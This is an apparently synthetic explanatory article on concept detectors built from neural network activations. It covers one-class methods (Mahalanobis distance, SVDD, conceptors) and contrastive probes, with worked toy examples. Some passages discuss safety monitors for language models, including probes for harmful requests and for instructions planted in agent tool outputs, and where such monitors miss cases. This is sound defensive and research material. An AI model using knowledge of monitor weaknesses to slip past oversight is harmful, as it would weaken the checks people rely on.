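# One-class and contrastive concept detectors in neural representations

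## Activations, concepts and detectors

A concept detector uses the internal state of a neural network to judge whether a concept, such as "dog" or "harmful request", is present in what the network is processing. Researchers build such detectors to find out what networks represent, and companies build them to monitor deployed systems. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed the detectors that Google has put into its Gemini models. Every detector starts from examples of its concept. A one-class detector uses only those examples and accepts inputs that lie close to them. Contrastive detectors also use negatives, which are examples of something else, and are trained to separate the two sets.

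### Activations

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a layer computes for one input is called an activation. It is a vector, so we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer then computes one vector per token. In some of the models that Chen, Kur and colleagues examined in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), each vector holds about 4,096 numbers.

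A prompt of a thousand tokens yields a thousand activations at a single layer, and a detector has to reduce them to one answer. Chen and colleagues use only the activation at the last token of the model's reply. Averaging over all tokens is an alternative, but it can dilute a signal that appears in only a few of them. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a simple detector that averaged its scores missed 99% of the attacks placed inside very long prompts, while a more elaborate one based on the highest-scoring window of ten tokens missed 3%.

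Researchers read activations instead of raw inputs mostly because raw inputs that are close together can depict different things. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, point out that a dog whose fur resembles a cat's can be closer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than cats of different breeds are to one another. Deeper layers tend to arrange inputs by what they depict. A layer can't add information about the input, but it can make information easier to extract. Alain and Bengio (2016) measured this effect in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They used ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each of a series of layers to predict the same categories. The classifier's error was 99% on the raw image and fell almost without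 interruption to 31% at the deepest layer in the series.

Alain and Bengio called these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because training a probe doesn't change the network. The word now means any small classifier trained on a frozen network's activations. Unless otherwise stated, a probe is contrastive. Running a probe adds little computation because the network computes the activations anyway.

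### Concepts as sets of examples

Nobody can write down what "striped" means in 4,096 coordinates, so analysts usually specify a concept by examples, as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues did in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). An analyst collects photographs of striped things, runs them through the network, and uses the resulting activations in place of a definition. In some experiments, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 images from a search engine, and the concept did not have to be among the categories that the network had learned to output.

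A detector built from examples treats whatever they have in common as the concept. If every dog in the set is standing on grass, grass may become part of "dog". If the set contains no greyhounds, the examples don't determine whether greyhounds count as dogs. A kind of input that appears in neither the positive nor the negative examples is an unseen class, and a detector in use will encounter many of them. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reports a separate problem from the probing literature: a probe may pick up a mere correlation between activation and concept, and the network may not use the same features in its own computation. This matters much more for explaining a network than for raising an alarm, where a dependable correlation may be enough.

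### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector turns an activation *x* into a single number, the score, which should be higher the more strongly the concept is present. For a linear probe the score is *w·x + b*, where *b* is a constant and *w* is a vector of weights, one for each entry of the activation. Moving the activation along *w* raises the score, so *w* serves as a concept direction. The "concept activation vectors" of Kim and colleagues are such directions. A one-class detector might instead score an activation by how close it is to the average of the known examples. Both kinds of detector flag the input if its score exceeds a threshold.

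Two rates describe how well those decisions turn out. Recall is the share of the inputs that ought to be flagged that the detector does flag. The false positive rate is the share of the inputs that ought not to be flagged that it flags all the same. Suppose a dog detector gives five dog photographs the scores 90, 70, 60, 50 and 40, and gives ten photographs of other things the scores 80, 45, 30, 25, 20, 20, 15, 10, 10 and 5. Three possible thresholds give these results:

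| Threshold | Dogs flagged | Recall | Others flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 55 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 85 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

Both rates depend on the threshold, so researchers often prefer a summary that does not. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 5 × 10 = 50 pairs of a dog and a non-dog. The non-dog with score 80 outranks four dogs and the one with score 45 outranks one, so the dog scores higher in 45 of the 50 pairs and the AUROC is 0.90.

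Despite this respectable AUROC, the detector finds only one dog in five if no false positives are allowed. The non-dog that scored 80 outscores four dogs, so AUROC counts only four pairs against the detector, but a threshold high enough to exclude that non-dog also excludes those four dogs. The medical review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* also describes AUROC as the average recall over all possible false positive rates from 0 to 100%. False positive rates below 5% make up only a twentieth of that range, so recall there has little effect on AUROC. A detector with no recall at false positive rates below 5% and perfect recall from there on would have an AUROC of 0.95.

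A safety monitor is often useful only at a very low false positive rate, because what it is meant to catch is rare. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a false positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms against at most 100 true ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which a false positive rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a rate of missed attacks. A poorly chosen threshold can create a lot of extra checking. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes that detect malicious instructions planted in text that an AI agent retrieves with its tools. At the default threshold, a probe trained on standard data sent a median of 315,000 of every million tool outputs for a second check, which would take about 88 hours at one second each.

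Detectors with similar AUROCs can catch very different shares of unsafe cases at a fixed false positive rate. On the language model LLaMA3-8B, the best of the detectors that Chen and colleagues fitted only to safe material had an AUROC of 0.937, and a probe trained with unsafe examples as well had 0.972. At a false positive rate of 5%, the first caught 46% of unsafe cases and the second 91%. On another model, Ministral-8B, a method with an AUROC of 0.892 caught fewer unsafe cases at that rate (46%) than one with an AUROC of 0.829 (69%).

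Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, went a step closer to practice by fixing each threshold on one set of data and then testing it on another. On a benchmark of high-stakes prompts, a monitor combining activations with features of the text had an AUROC of 0.957 but a recall of 64% at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Part of that shortfall comes from caution in setting the threshold. Gao required 95% confidence that the true rate was within the limit and had only 69 negatives to calibrate on, and on the test data the monitor raised false alarms at a rate of just 0.7%. (Fewer than 59 independent negatives could not have supported any threshold on those terms.)

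Gao reports that on AgentDojo, a test of agents exposed to planted instructions, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 positive cases at the 5% false positive setting. These results aren't directly comparable, because the AUROC ranks single attempts at a task, while the alarm policy covers cases of ten attempts and counts a false alarm if any safe attempt in a case triggers it. If the attempts were independent, a 5% false positive rate per attempt would become about 40% per case, so the threshold had to be far stricter than one would expect from the AUROC.

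### What negatives change

Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, illustrate the difference between the two families with a classifier trained to separate fruits from vegetables. Given a cat, it must output "fruit" or "vegetable", and either label is wrong. A contrastive detector for "fruit" has much the same problem. Its training fixed a boundary between fruits and vegetables, and the cat falls on one side or the other even though no training example determined which. A one-class detector for "fruit" has a boundary around the known fruits, so it can reject the cat for being unlike all of them.

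One-class detectors may not be the better choice even when surprises are likely. Khan and Madden note that, with examples on only one side, it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction, or which features distinguish the class from everything else. A boundary loose enough to admit an unfamiliar fruit may also admit a tennis ball. Testing the detector on held-out fruits gives an estimate of recall, since it measures how often the detector wrongly rejects fruit, but estimating how often it wrongly accepts other things requires examples that are not fruit.

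Work on one-class detectors goes under several names. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) complain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that closely related fields have studied the same problem separately. In open-set recognition, for instance, a classifier must sort inputs into several known classes and detect inputs that belong to none of them. One-class classification is the extreme case with a single known class. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) is the general term for inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training examples.

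### Inside the class or outside it

The word "positive" has two meanings in this literature, and they can be opposites. Khan and Madden use it for the target class, whose examples the detector is fitted to. Chen and colleagues fit their detector to safe material, but the positives in their evaluation are the unsafe cases, which lie outside the target class. Always defining recall and false positive rate in terms of the cases that should be flagged, whether they lie inside or outside the target class, avoids the confusion.

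The two usages reflect two ways of using a detector. A concept detector is fitted to its target class and fires on inputs inside it, so one fitted to dogs flags dogs. An anomaly monitor is fitted to normal behaviour and fires on inputs outside it. Suppose a user makes a harmless request of a kind nobody anticipated, such as a request for a crossword in Welsh. A one-class detector fitted to harmful requests rejects it as unlike its examples, and so correctly does not fire. A one-class monitor fitted to ordinary requests may also reject it as unlike its examples, but the monitor fires when it rejects an input, so the result is a false alarm. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that their own method may score harmless inputs as anomalous if they are of a kind underrepresented in the safe data. If the request is instead harmful and of a new kind, rejection by the concept detector is a miss, while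 rejection by the monitor is a correct detection.

The switch also changes what the available data can measure. Held-out examples of the target class can be used to estimate a concept detector's recall. For a monitor, the same examples give the false alarm rate, at least on traffic that resembles the sample, but they can't be used to estimate recall.

Closeness to known examples measures only whether an input is new, not whether it is wrong. For example, with cats as the normal class, Ruff and colleagues would call a dog an anomaly and a new breed of cat a novelty, but essentially the same methods detect both.

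A toy example with two-dimensional activations is enough to explain the problem. The task is to detect dogs, and each class forms a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

| Class | Centre | Place in training | Correct response of a dog detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known dogs | (4, 0) | Positive examples | Fire |
| Cars | (0, 0) | The only negatives | Stay silent |
| Horses | (4, 4) | Unseen | Stay silent |
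| A new kind of dog | (4, −4) | Unseen | Fire |

A one-class detector is trained only on the known dogs, while a contrastive detector is trained on the known dogs and the cars. The centres of the cars, the horses and the new dogs are each 4 units from the centre of the known dogs, far enough that the clouds of points hardly overlap. The horses and the new dogs are mirror images of each other across the line that joins the cars to the known dogs. If the detector is used as a monitor and the known dogs represent normal behaviour, the correct responses in the last column are reversed, so the monitor should raise an alarm for cars and horses but not for either kind of dog.

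## Detectors built from positive examples alone

A one-class detector needs a rule for how far an activation may lie from the positive examples and still count as a member of the class. The examples alone don't determine this rule, so every method adds an assumption about the shape of the class. In the formulas below, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ are the activations of the *n* positive examples and *μ* is their mean.

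### Distance from the mean

Perhaps the simplest score is cosine similarity to the class mean:

*s(x) = x·μ / (‖x‖ ‖μ‖)*

Here ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x*, and the score is the cosine of the angle between *x* and *μ*. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This assumes that the class fills a cone with its tip at the origin, so that only the direction of an activation matters. In the toy example, where the known dogs centre on (4, 0), the centre of the horses at (4, 4) gets a score of 0.71. The cars are a bigger problem because they surround the origin and so point in every direction. A car at (0.5, 0) gets the maximum score of 1.

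Euclidean distance, ‖*x* − *μ*‖, doesn't depend on the position of the origin, but it assumes that the class has the same spread in every direction. If every vector has length 1, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity give the same ranking of which vectors are closest, because ‖*x* − *y*‖² = 2(1 − cos(*x*, *y*)). Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Trust The Typical*. They use embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent a whole text, and scale each one to length 1.

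Real classes are rarely round. Mahalanobis distance measures how far *x* is from the mean in units of the class's own spread in each direction:

*d(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)*

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each coordinate varies within the class and how the coordinates vary together. The score is minus the distance *d*, so nearer activations score higher. Ruff and colleagues note that this amounts to fitting a Gaussian distribution to the class and measuring how probable *x* is under it, since the logarithm of a Gaussian density is −½*d*² plus a constant. The method assumes that the class forms a single ellipsoid, densest in the middle.

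To see the difference, stretch the cloud of known dogs so that its standard deviation is 3 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, with the centre still at (4, 0). Take two new activations, P and Q:

| Activation | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | Share of dogs with a larger Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (8, 0) | 4 | 4 / 3 = 1.33 | 41% |
| Q = (4, 2) | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4 | 0.03% |

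Q is more dog-like than P by Euclidean distance, but P is far more dog-like by Mahalanobis distance, because dogs often stray 4 units along the first axis and almost never stray 2 units along the second. The Euclidean boundary that contains 95% of these dogs is a circle with a radius of about 5.9, which covers nearly four times the area of the equivalent Mahalanobis ellipse. On embeddings of 10,000 harmless and 2,000 toxic texts, Ganguly and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 with Euclidean distance, both measured from the harmless mean.

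Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which the class varies a lot, but something else may differ from the class in exactly those directions. The centre of the cars, at (0, 0), is now only 1.33 from the dogs, so the detector accepts it. A single ellipsoid also fits poorly when the class has several clumps. If all the dogs are either very large or very small, their mean may fall where there are no dogs, and that empty spot gets the highest score. A mixture of several Gaussians can fit such a class if the analyst chooses a suitable number of them.

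### Setting the threshold

Each of these scores needs a threshold for acceptance, usually set at a quantile of the scores for positive examples. Suppose an analyst scores 200 held-out dog activations and sets the threshold to reject the ten lowest. The detector then accepts 190 of the 200, so its estimated recall is 95%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. This estimate holds only for dogs like those in the sample, but it doesn't require the class to be Gaussian or to have any other particular shape.

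Even a detector that assigned random scores would reach 95% recall with this procedure, but its false positive rate would also be 95%.

The same gap remains even when the score suits the class well. In the original toy example, with round clouds, a one-class detector with 95% recall accepts everything within 2.45 units of the dogs' centre. The horses' centre is 4 units from the dogs' centre, and about 4% of horses fall inside the detector's boundary. If the horses' centre were only 2 units away, about 58% would fall inside. The dog examples, threshold and recall are the same in both cases, so no calculation on the dogs alone could distinguish the two cases.

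Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, argue that a detector optimised only to avoid rejecting its target class should accept the whole space. Penalising loose boundaries without negative examples requires assuming a distribution for the negatives, and Tax and Duin assume they are spread uniformly around the class. The expected share of negatives accepted is then proportional to the volume inside the boundary, so the best detector at a given recall is the one with the smallest volume. They estimate that volume by scattering artificial outliers around the examples and counting how many the detector accepts.

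This method needs many more artificial outliers as dimensions are added. If the class fills a cube, and the outliers come from a cube with edges 10% longer, the larger cube has 2.6 times the volume in 10 dimensions but about 14,000 times the volume in 100, so almost no outlier lands inside the class's cube, where it would be informative. For a class of handwritten threes, Tax and Duin used 100,000 artificial outliers even after reducing each image from 1,024 pixels to about 30 numbers. The assumption that outliers are spread uniformly is also doubtful for concept detectors. For a dog detector, horses are outliers, and their activations tend to cluster together, probably rather close to those of dogs.

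### Drawing the boundary directly

A full density gives a boundary for every level of recall, but a detector with one threshold needs only one boundary. Two well-known methods fit that boundary directly.

Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, introduced, looks for the smallest sphere around the examples. With centre *c* and radius *R*, it solves

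minimise *R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ*, subject to *‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ* and *ξᵢ ≥ 0*

The slack ξᵢ is zero for an example inside the sphere and grows with its distance outside. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for leaving examples out and is also an upper limit on the share left out. Setting ν to 0.05 therefore has roughly the same effect as using a 5% quantile, but on the training examples. The centre is a weighted average of only the examples on or outside the boundary, the "support vectors" that give the method its name. The position of an unusual dog can therefore affect the sphere a great deal, while moving a typical one slightly has no effect.

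A plain sphere makes the same assumption as Euclidean distance. Replacing each dot product in the calculation with a kernel function makes the boundary more flexible. The common choice is the Gaussian kernel, *k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²)*. In effect, the method then fits its sphere in a space with many more dimensions, and the corresponding boundary in activation space can bend or break into separate pieces. The assumption is now mainly about scale, which is set by the width *s*. The boundary follows every detail of the sample when *s* is small and returns to the plain sphere as *s* grows large. Tax and Duin point out that requiring 5% rejection determines only one of ν and *s*, so they needed artificial outliers to choose the other.

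The one-class support vector machine (SVM) comes from Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. Their aim was a simple region that a new example of the class falls outside with a probability of at most ν. The method looks for a flat boundary that has the examples on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible:

minimise *½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ*, subject to *w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ* and *ξᵢ ≥ 0*

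Here φ is the mapping that the kernel implies, and the detector accepts *x* if *w·φ(x)* is at least ρ. Without a kernel, φ(*x*) is *x*, and the origin acts as the only negative example. This happens to suit the toy example, where the cars are at the origin. The boundary is a roughly vertical line between cars and dogs, similar to a contrastive detector's. The detector also accepts the horses, because the region it accepts has no upper limit.

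With a Gaussian kernel, the region does close. Since *k(x, x)* = 1, every activation has length 1 in the mapped space and so lies on the unit sphere. The one-class SVM's flat boundary cuts a cap off this sphere, and so does SVDD's spherical boundary. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) proves that the two methods are equivalent whenever all examples lie on the unit sphere. The choice between them matters only for other kernels or for raw activations of varying length.

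### Neighbours and reconstruction

Nearest-neighbour detectors keep all the examples and score a new activation by minus its distance to the *k*-th nearest one. They don't fit a global shape, so the class can be curved or split into any number of clumps, as long as the examples cover all of it. Using *k* = 5 instead of *k* = 1, for example, prevents a single cat mislabelled as a dog from making the detector accept other activations near it.

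Using one distance threshold for the whole class also relies on the examples being about equally dense everywhere. If there are a thousand photographs of labradors and ten of greyhounds, the ten lie far apart, and a threshold suited to labradors rejects most new greyhounds. Ganguly and colleagues adapt to this by putting a ball around each example, just large enough to hold its *k* nearest neighbours, and recording whether a new activation falls inside any ball. Balls in sparse regions are larger and accept activations farther from their centres, so a lone outlier in the training set gets a very large ball.

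Reconstruction methods assume instead that the class lies on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An encoder *E* compresses an activation to a few numbers, a decoder *D* tries to restore it, and the score is minus the squared error:

*s(x) = −‖x − D(E(x))‖²*

In principal component analysis (PCA), the encoder keeps the coordinates of *x* along the directions in which the class varies most, and the surface is flat. An autoencoder is a neural network trained for the same task, and its surface can curve. Compression is necessary because a network with enough capacity could otherwise copy any input unchanged, including inputs outside the class.

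Salehi and colleagues identify two assumptions behind the score. The autoencoder must reconstruct new members of the class about as well as the training examples, and everything else worse. The first assumption can fail on images, where a reconstruction that is perfect except for a one-pixel shift has a large error. The second can fail even with PCA. If the stretched dog activations are compressed to their position along the first axis, an activation at (400, 0) has no reconstruction error. Reconstruction error measures distance from the surface and ignores position along it, while Mahalanobis distance counts both.

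### Conceptors

PCA has to either keep or drop each direction. Jaeger (2014), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, encountered this problem in networks of 100 artificial neurons that he drove with simple signals. When the signal was a sine wave, a few directions held nearly all the activity, but the activations spread at least slightly into all 100 dimensions. Projecting onto every direction in use would have excluded nothing, and any cutoff between high-activity and low-activity directions would have been arbitrary.

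Jaeger's solution, the conceptor, is a matrix *C* that leaves the class's activations almost unchanged while keeping its own entries small. It minimises

*E[‖x − Cx‖²] + α⁻²‖C‖²*

where *E* here stands for the average over the class and ‖*C*‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term alone would favour the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and the second alone would favour zero. The minimum has an exact formula:

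*C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹*, with *R = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ*

*R* is the correlation matrix of the class's activations and *I* is the identity. Along each principal direction of *R*, let σ be the mean squared size of the activations. The conceptor multiplies that component by σ/(σ + α⁻²), a number between 0 and 1. The parameter α, which Jaeger calls the aperture, controls how weak a direction can be before the conceptor suppresses it. A class with three principal directions might look like this:

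| Mean squared activation σ | Factor at α = 1 | Factor at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Average factor | 0.47 | 0.83 |

The average of the factors is the conceptor's quota. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) describes it as a soft version of the fraction of dimensions that the class occupies. That paper and *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) multiply a language model's activations by *C* to steer the model, which means changing its behaviour. The 2024 paper argues that a conceptor can describe complex patterns better than a single point such as the mean, which discards the correlations between activations.

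A conceptor *C* can be used as a detector by scoring each activation *x* by the share of its squared length that *C* retains, *xᵀCx/‖x‖²*. For the round cloud of known dogs, the diagonal entries of *R* are 17 (the squared mean, 16, plus the variance, 1) and 1. With α = 1, the centre of the dogs scores 0.94 and the centre of the horses scores 0.72.

The point (−4, 0), however, also scores 0.94, because *x* and −*x* always get the same score. A conceptor describes which directions a class occupies but not which side of the origin it is on. This is not a problem for *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, which pools activations from positive and negative sentiment to capture the full range of the concept. But a detector for positive sentiment alone would also need a way to distinguish the two sides of the origin.

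The main difference between a conceptor and a Mahalanobis distance is that *R*, unlike a covariance matrix, is not centred on the class mean. The conceptor removes part of an activation *x*, and *xᵀ(I − C)x* measures that part. Because *I − C = α⁻²(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹*, this measure is proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance of *x* from the origin, with *R* in place of Σ and a small constant added to the spread in every direction. Jaeger also defines AND, OR and NOT for conceptors, and *I − C* is the NOT of *C*.

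### Why high dimension is difficult

All these methods look better in two-dimensional examples than they do in high dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Three hundred examples can vary in at most 299 directions around their mean, so the estimated variance in the other 3,797 is exactly zero and Σ has no inverse. The estimate implies that a dog can never deviate from the mean in those directions, although every new dog does.

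Having more examples than dimensions makes the calculation possible but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. Suppose the class is Gaussian and there are 8,192 examples, twice the number of dimensions. The squared Mahalanobis distances of the training examples average about 4,096, while those of new examples of the same class average about 8,200, because the fitted ellipsoid is too narrow in the directions where the sample happened to vary little. A threshold taken from the training examples would reject virtually every new dog. A threshold taken from held-out examples restores recall, but the errors in Σ still make the ranking less accurate.

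Distances from the mean also concentrate in high dimensions. For a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation 1 in each direction, the typical distance from the mean is about 1.25 in two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.66. In 4,096 dimensions it is 64, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so nearly all of the class lies in a thin shell far from the mean. Ganguly and colleagues observed this in 10,000 embeddings of harmless text in 1,024 dimensions, whose distances closely followed the theoretical curve. An activation exactly at the mean would get the best possible score, even though nothing in the class resembles it.

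A third difficulty remains even if the mean and covariance are known perfectly. Photographs of dogs differ in lighting, background and pose, and most of the variance in their activations may have nothing to do with being a dog. In the earlier example, the horses are 4 standard deviations from the dogs in one direction. In two dimensions, distance from the dogs' mean separates the two with an AUROC of 0.99. If we add 4,094 dimensions in which dogs and horses vary in the same way, the horses' squared distance is still larger by 16 on average, but chance variation in the other dimensions has a standard deviation of about 90, and the AUROC drops to 0.55. One coordinate still contains all the information that separates dogs from horses, but a detector trained only on dogs cannot identify which one.

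More flexible methods have the same problem. Ruff and colleagues note that the number of examples needed to estimate a density without assuming its form grows exponentially with the dimension. Deep density models don't reliably help either, because some assign higher density to unseen classes than to the class they were trained on.

### Remedies and their assumptions

Shrinkage repairs the covariance matrix. It replaces the estimate with a blend,

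*Σ_λ = (1 − λ)Σ + λτI*

where τ is the average variance over all directions and λ lies between 0 and 1. Every direction now has some spread, so the inverse exists. At λ = 1 the result is Euclidean distance again, up to scale. The assumption is that a direction with little or no measured variance is probably an ordinary direction that the sample failed to explore. If dogs really do agree almost exactly on some feature, shrinkage blurs it. The constant α⁻² has the same effect in a conceptor. Shrinkage does nothing about irrelevant variance, since the AUROC of 0.55 came from a covariance matrix with no errors to repair.

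Projection reduces the number of dimensions before the detector is fitted. Tax and Duin used PCA to reduce their handwritten digits from 1,024 dimensions to about 30, which kept 75% of the variance. A covariance matrix for 30 dimensions has only 465 distinct entries, which 400 training images per digit can estimate much better. But PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and a one-class detector may need the directions in which they vary least. Projecting the stretched dogs onto their first axis puts the activation Q, which almost no dog resembles, exactly at the mean. The features that all dogs share have low variance among dogs, so a projection fitted to dogs is likely to discard them. Adding the reconstruction error to the score restores what the projection removed, including the noise.

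Training a network on the positives themselves might produce better features. Deep SVDD, a neural version of support vector data description, trains a network φ to map the examples as close as possible to a fixed point *c*, by minimising the average of ‖φ(*xᵢ*) − *c*‖². This objective has a trivial solution, which is to map every input to *c*. Salehi and colleagues report that this collapse happens when training goes on long enough. Ruff and colleagues list several ways to prevent it, including freezing the network's features and adding negative examples.

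According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and each input combines only a few of these directions. A sparse autoencoder is designed to recover them. It expands an activation into a much longer list of features, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero, and learns to rebuild the activation from the rest. In some of the models Chen and colleagues studied, it turns 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active for a typical input.

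The longer list of features helps because similar inputs tend to activate the same ones. Chen and colleagues group the safe examples into clusters and keep only the features that are most often active on safe text. They score a new input by its distance to the nearest cluster centre, using only those features. They also prove that the number of safe examples needed grows in proportion to the number of features active in a neighbourhood, but only logarithmically with the number of dimensions. The proof assumes that neighbouring inputs share active features, and in practice the autoencoder must also have found features that matter for the concept.

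A safety monitor that keeps only the features safe text often activates would drop a feature that fires only on instructions for building a bomb. The distance would then leave out the clearest sign of danger, though the monitor could still detect that the usual features were missing. A second method from Chen and colleagues avoids this problem by rebuilding the original activation from the retained features and scoring the error, so whatever the selection left out counts as evidence that the input is unusual.

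## Detectors trained against negatives

In the 4,096-dimensional example, the one-class detector reached an AUROC of only 0.55 because the direction that separates dogs from horses can't be estimated from dog examples alone. Suppose an analyst instead averages 300 dog activations and 300 horse activations from the same distributions, subtracts one mean from the other, and scores new activations along the resulting direction. The expected AUROC is about 0.96 even with only 600 examples, and the best possible value is 0.998.

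### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe scores an activation by *w·x + b*, and several methods can choose *w*. The simplest is the difference of class means:

*w = μ₊ − μ₋*

Here *μ₊* is the mean of the positives and *μ₋* is the mean of the negatives. This direction keeps the two means furthest apart when activations are projected onto it. If *b* puts the boundary halfway between the means, the probe assigns each activation to the class with the nearer mean. The probe does not account for how widely each class spreads.

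Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes the spread into account. It maximises the squared gap between the projected means divided by the variance within the classes:

*J(w) = (w·(μ₊ − μ₋))² / (wᵀΣw)*

The maximum is at *w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)*, where Σ is the within-class covariance, pooled over both classes. If the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, makes fewer errors than this one with a suitable *b*. If the variance within a class is the same in every direction, LDA reduces to the difference of means.

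Logistic regression makes no assumption about the shape of either class. It models the probability that the concept is present as

*p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))*

and chooses *w* and *b* to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it have the most influence, since an example with a probability of 0.999 for its correct label has little room to improve.

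For the known dogs and cars of the toy example, all three methods give the same direction, (4, 0), and the same boundary, a vertical line halfway between the two centres. With equal numbers of dogs and cars, logistic regression gives *b* = −8, so an activation at the dogs' centre has a score of 8 and a probability of 0.9997.

The methods diverge when there are more dimensions than examples. LDA then has the same problem as Mahalanobis distance, which is that Σ has no inverse. Shrinkage helps again, and full shrinkage gives the difference of means. Logistic regression's problem is that its weights grow without limit. In 4,096 dimensions, some flat boundary will almost always separate 600 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random, and scaling up *w* then always improves the fit. *Probing the Probes* (2025) points out that the direction of *w* can still settle. Under stochastic gradient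 descent, a standard training procedure that takes many small steps, it approaches the direction of a linear two-class SVM, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. Adam, another common optimiser, leads to significantly different solutions.

Analysts usually prevent the runaway growth with a penalty on the length of *w*, and the size of the penalty affects the direction of *w*. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) analyses ridge regression, which uses least squares with such a penalty to fit *w·x* to labels of +1 and −1. As the penalty grows, the direction approaches the difference of means. With few examples and many dimensions, the choice of method may therefore matter less than one might expect.

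### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues made probes of this kind a standard interpretability tool. To find a direction for "striped", they train a linear classifier to separate activations of striped things from activations of random photographs, and use its weights as the concept activation vector (CAV). They then use this direction in a test called TCAV, which measures whether the concept affects a network's output. For example, they move the activation of each zebra photograph a tiny distance along the "striped" direction and check whether the network's score for "zebra" rises. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which it does. A direction with no consistent effect should score about 0.5.

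Training on any two sets of images produces a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, each time with a new batch of random negatives, and keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test can reject a direction whose effect depends on one particular batch, but a stable direction can pass it and still represent something broader than its label. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, the top three were all pinstripes, presumably because photographs of chief executives contain suits and ties.

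Training hundreds of classifiers per concept is slow in large networks. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, replace the classifier with a subtraction:

*v = μ₊ − μ_all*

Here *μ_all* is the mean of the positives and negatives together. It lies on the line between the two class means, so *v* points in the same direction as *μ₊ − μ₋* but is shorter. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, *v* is half as long.

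Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with SVMs on image networks, using 60 images of each concept and 60 random images. FastCAV was 46 times faster on average and about as accurate. Its accuracy was 89% on ResNet-50, against 87% for the SVM, and 90% on the larger ConvNeXt-XXL, against 93% for the SVM. FastCAV was also more accurate than full LDA on various networks. LDA is the better method in theory whenever the spread is uneven, but 120 examples contain very little information about a covariance matrix with hundreds of thousands of rows.

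### The same dogs against different negatives

In the toy example, an analyst can keep the known dogs as positives and change only the negatives. The table gives the difference-of-means direction and the score at the centre of each class for three negative sets. The boundary is halfway between the positive and negative means, and the detector fires when the score is positive.

| Negatives | Direction *w* | Known dogs | Cars | Horses | New kind of dog |
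|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | (4, 0) | 8 | −8 | 8 | 8 |
| Horses | (0, −4) | 8 | 8 | −8 | 24 |
| Half cars, half horses | (2, −2) | 4 | −4 | −4 | 12 |

The top two rows use the same dogs, but their directions are at right angles. The detector trained against cars gives a horse the same score as a known dog, and the one trained against horses gives a car that score. Each detector learned one difference between dogs and its negatives, and the choice of negatives determined which difference it learned. The detector trained against mixed negatives gives the right answer for all four classes, but it gets the new dogs right only by luck, because they lie on the opposite side of the known dogs from the horses.

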